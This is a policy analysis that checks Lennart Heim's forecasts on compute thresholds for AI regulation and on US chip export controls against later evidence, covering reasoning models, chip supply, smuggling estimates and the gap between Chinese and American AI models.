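In September 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler revised their paper, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its results improved the longer it spent. Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the rapid growth of pretraining might be ending and that developers would put more compute into running models instead. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warned that the assumptions behind compute thresholds might be breaking down. OpenAI's decision not to use 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining fits that account.

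Training models to reason produced large gains for the compute it used. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, compared o1 with GPT-4o, its probable base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the pretraining compute.

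R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, shows that a compute threshold can miss a capable model. It matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, with training compute well below the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that the base model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. According to Epoch AI, reasoning training on the same base, in an experimental version called R1-Zero, added about a fifth to the compute and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent.

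These models put three of Heim and Koessler's expectations to the test.

They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14 per cent. This justification soon failed, as R1-Zero's reasoning training took about 20 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, and Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Heim's own position appears to have changed too, though the evidence is a study he co-wrote, in which Erben and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting a model's parameters. California's law also counts later fine-tuning.

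Heim and Koessler did not expect the link between compute and risk to break abruptly, and thought any change would take an extended period. Their forecast was partly right, since the link has not broken but did weaken within months. Erben and colleagues acknowledged the weakening and wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

Heim and Koessler also doubted that improvements after pretraining would let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. This forecast has held up better. According to Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning models improved on certain benchmarks by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. That is within the range of 5 to 20 times that Heim and Koessler had cited for such improvements, and they had suggested that regulators leave a margin of about tenfold.

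Running a model for longer also has limits. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it ran for long enough. Ruiloba Portilla's data point to a smaller effect. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million text fragments of output, against 111,000 for those trained with 10^25. They therefore needed 14 times as much output to make up for having a tenth of the training compute. Scores also stopped rising once the output reached a certain length, though newer models generally keep improving for longer before they level off.

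Counting reasoning training better would not answer critics' other objections. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and regulators typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Companies also improve finished models by giving them tools such as web search or code execution, which adds nothing to their training compute. *Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold law imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

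Heim replies that a threshold is only a first filter, so some mistakes are acceptable. Epoch AI partly agreed, arguing that regulators can still use compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, because the most capable ones will probably keep coming from the biggest spenders. Heim's argument is strongest in the EU, where the Commission can classify a model like R1 as a systemic risk despite its low training compute, if the Commission's small staff notices in time. It is much weaker in California, where the law doesn't cover a model below 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is.

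## Export controls, chip supply and Chinese AI: the forecasts and the record

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Since 2023, Heim has forecast how much compute China would have under the controls and how good Chinese models would become. His compute forecasts have been more accurate than his forecasts about models.

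### The 2023 forecast

In the June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim said the chip controls would become "exponentially more effective over time" but were not yet holding Chinese developers back. If the fastest chip that China may buy stays the same while the fastest chip sold elsewhere doubles in speed every year, a Chinese developer needs twice as many chips to keep up after one year and 16 times as many after four. Heim thought a developer could manage the first doubling but would find a sixteenfold increase very hard. Leading developers were also adding chips to their clusters. If they double the number every year, a Chinese cluster has to grow fourfold a year to match them, or 256-fold in four years.

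Chips have improved more slowly than in this example. Nvidia's H100 does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as the A100 of 2020, and the B200, which began shipping at the end of 2024, does about 2.5 times as much as the H100. That is an eightfold gain in four years, half of Heim's figure.

Heim also thought the 2022 rule was flawed because it covered only chips that combined high computing speed with an interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the bandwidth to about 400, left the computing speed unchanged and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Heim estimated that the slower connection made training 10 per cent less efficient, or 30 per cent "if you're really lucky", and wanted a penalty of tenfold or more. He therefore did not expect the compute used for China's largest models to fall steadily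 behind under the rules of the time.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the rule. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the department believed that Nvidia's modified chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Heim also estimated that the penalty for using them would be small, and this was borne out when DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, one of those chips.

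Heim had suggested covering more chips and lowering the bandwidth limit, and he worried that a limit on computing speed alone would apply to a MacBook within five years. The department instead dropped the bandwidth test and limited total performance and performance relative to chip size. It treated chips not designed for data centres separately.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It does about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, and matching one B200 takes about 17 H20s. That is close to Heim's sixteenfold gap, but most of the actual gap came from the stricter rule, and only a factor of 2.5 came from better chips elsewhere.

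### What happened to the rules

Heim's forecast depended on the government enforcing and tightening the controls. Since 2025 it has tightened some and loosened others:

- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework for rationing chip exports. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main requirements applied.
- April 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China. That summer it agreed to allow them again in return for a 15 per cent fee.
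- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip. A rule of January 2026 set up case-by-case licences.
- May 2026: The government issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries.
- November 2026: The government issued a rule on overseas data centres.
- 3 December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about smuggling.

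The H200 decision undid much of the effect Heim had forecast. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the B200's advantage over the best chip China may buy fell from about 17-fold to 2.5-fold. The January rule caps shipments of each chip at half the number that American buyers have bought. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that drew on Heim's earlier analysis, calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 including AMD's competing chip. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at up to one million chips. Also in January, Congress was considering limits on Chinese access to chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two moves sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted.

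Heim's forecast that the export controls would grow more effective cannot yet be tested, because it depended on the limit on permitted chips staying the same or falling, and the government raised the limit. He called enforcement "another big question" and did not predict that the controls would be well enforced.

### Heim's figures for 2025

In January 2025 many commentators took DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the controls had failed. Heim and Sihao Huang replied that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023 and had not had time to work. They said that Chinese companies were still using data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, and that the test would come when those data centres had to be replaced or expanded. In February, Ashley Lin and Heim argued in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that Huawei's AI chips were "falling further behind" and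 called for limits on Nvidia's H20.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025, Heim predicted that China would likely match American models that year while the United States kept roughly ten times as much compute. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them cheaply. Similarly, China could train a few excellent models but lack the chips to serve many users or run as many experiments as the United States.

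Heim gave several figures for chip supply in that article and in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an interview from August 2025. Later estimates differ from most of them:

| Subject | Heim's figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Tens of thousands in the highest estimates | 140,000 in 2024; the equivalent of 312,000 H100s in 2025 |
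| H20 sales after the ban was lifted | Projections of a million | None reported or expected by Nvidia in August 2025 |
| Huawei's lag behind the best American chips | About four years | Three to four years |

Heim took the figure of 200,000 Ascends from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Epoch AI later estimated four times as many. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, higher estimates included Ascends that Huawei built from dies (pieces of processor silicon) it had obtained illicitly from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In April, Heim had estimated that there were about three million of these dies, enough for 1.5 million of Huawei's best chip, the 910C, which uses two. He had also written that Chinese firms had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, for the next few years, so by his own account Huawei had the parts to make far more than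 200,000 chips.

The error weakens one of Heim's arguments against selling the H20. He said that a million H20s would be five times what Huawei could produce, but they would have only slightly exceeded its actual output. In raw computing power, they would have equalled only 150,000 H100s. His other argument does not depend on Huawei's output. The H20 has faster memory than the 910C, and memory speed matters a great deal when a model answers users or reasons at length.

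Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s to China before the April ban. After the ban's reversal, it reported no H20 sales to China for its second quarter and assumed none in its outlook (Bishop, 2025, *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*). Heim had cited the projection of a million sales without endorsing it, so this is at most a small forecasting error.

The smuggling estimates are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took its 2024 figure from a CNAS estimate with a range of 17,500 to 780,000 chips, and simulated the 2025 figure from news reports and assumptions. A single case, in which Supermicro executives were accused of plotting to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, raised the 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000. Heim's range now looks too low, although the bottom of the 2024 range overlaps it.

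Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators from both parties asked him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written evidence, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Huang acknowledged the smuggling but gave no figure to compare with Heim's.

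Heim's forecast about the quality of Huawei's chips has held up. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia's best chip has 6.75 times the peak speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

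### The gap in total compute

ChinaTalk estimated that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, out of about 20 million worldwide:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
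| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Nick Corvino, in a companion article for ChinaTalk, started from what Chinese models need for training and for serving users and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement depends heavily on his assumption that China uses only 20 per cent of its chips at any time, which raises his minimum of 558,000 to 2.8 million. At 40 per cent, the answer would have been 1.4 million.

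Heim's ratio of ten to one is the highest these figures allow. It holds if only the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China count as Chinese and every other chip in the world counts as American. If the chips China uses remotely also count as Chinese, the United States could have at most about six times China's computing power, and that figure still includes chips owned by other countries. Heim was right that the American lead was large, but he probably overstated it.

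New production favours the United States more heavily. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. This fits Heim's expectation that the controls would matter more over time.

But the H200s that the January 2026 rule allows would give China about as much compute as Huawei's whole output for the year. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

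It is unclear how many H200s China will buy. The orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its count. Chinese buyers also have reason to be wary. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* explained that the H20 ban came without warning and left companies that relied on the chip exposed.

### The gap in model capability

The best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

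Heim predicted that China would likely match American models in 2025. He did not define "match", but a year after his deadline the best Chinese open-weight model was still slightly behind, so the prediction was partly right. The true gap may be wider than three months because, as Heim and Huang pointed out, American companies keep some of their best models private. It could also be narrower, because Raschka's calculation leaves out Chinese models that are not open-weight.

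Heim had been more sceptical about Chinese AI in 2023. He told Wiblin and Harris that people often exaggerated China's progress and that its proposed censorship rules would badly hurt the industry if they took effect. Chinese developers have since done better than those remarks suggested.

Heim and Huang also claimed that export controls would "significantly impact" China's leading models if the next generation needed 100,000 chips for training. This claim is harder to judge. At least one American model did need that many, since Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 160,000 H100s 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The gap in capability between American and Chinese models still stayed small, which counts against the claim unless Heim and Huang meant that Chinese developers would pay more for the same result.

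Heim has also postponed the expected effect of the controls more than once. In June 2023 he said they were not yet working, in January 2025 that they had not had time to work, and in April 2025 that they "may eventually bite harder". He had good reasons each time, including the H800 loophole and the TSMC dies, but the April forecast has no date and is too vague to test.

A three-month gap does not show that the controls failed. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use less than a tenth of the compute inside China. That compute is split across companies and chip types, but Corvino assumed that China has a training cluster equivalent to about 128,000 H100s. These figures support Heim's factory comparison, in which a country with far less compute can still produce a few leading models.

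Chinese developers also have ways around the controls. More than two thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from foreign chips that China bought legally, smuggled in or uses abroad. Remote access to chips abroad is the largest part. Heim noted in the August 2025 interview that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has built many clusters in Malaysia, where it can buy whatever chips it wants. If Chinese models are good because developers still have plenty of American chips, their success is weak evidence of what stricter controls would do.

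Distillation also lets a developer copy a stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work behind them. People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. A 2026 Brookings commentary called distillation an important problem but argued that it could not easily explain how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come to the best American models. China also has many talented researchers and is investing heavily in AI.

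The gap also doesn't show that the controls worked, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips", and that it needed about four times as much compute as its rivals for the same results. This is good evidence that the controls burdened one company, but it doesn't show whether Chinese models would otherwise have been level, ahead or still three months behind.

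### Whether the controls backfired

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress because chip scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. Lin and Heim replied in the RAND commentary that American companies were pursuing efficiency too, and that a chip shortage limits the experiments researchers use to find better methods. They added that if less compute led to better ideas, startups with little of it would be ahead. This last point is weak, because most startups also lack money and staff, whereas DeepSeek mainly lacked chips.

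The more serious charge is that the controls gave China's chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*, reported a 4,300 per cent rise in revenue at the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon just as Nvidia announced that it had sold no H20s to China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as the controls tightened, and that developers had begun to use them for popular models and some training runs. Chinese companies now supply about half of the compute in China. Developers who have adapted their software to Chinese chips have less reason to return to Nvidia, and the repeated changes in American policy discourage them further. Heim accepted part of this in August 2025, when he said that the United States, through its policy, had told Huawei to make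 its own chips and that "there's no going back".

China's chipmakers are growing, but from a low base, and they still depend on foreign parts. All the AI chips Cambricon has sold provide about as much computing power as 44,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 2 per cent of the compute available to China. Huawei built its leading chip of 2025 with TSMC dies and Korean memory. According to Epoch AI, if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

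Chris McGuire, a former US official, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that in 2019 Huawei designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, on paper, and TSMC made it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and its next one was substantially worse. But McGuire's estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025, which was similar to Heim's, was too low.

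The two sides are partly describing different controls. Limits on chip sales increase demand for Chinese chips and probably sped up investment in them. Limits on chipmaking machines restrict how many chips China can make and how good they are, and have so far kept those chips from catching up with Nvidia's. In 2023 Heim was more confident about restricting China's ability to make advanced chips than about restricting sales, which he called "more debatable", and the evidence since then supports that judgment.

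The limits on chipmaking machinery may not constrain China indefinitely. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued that export controls can at best slow China's efforts. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, before 2030. Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with stacked processor layers in 2030, a design that fits in more transistors without those machines.
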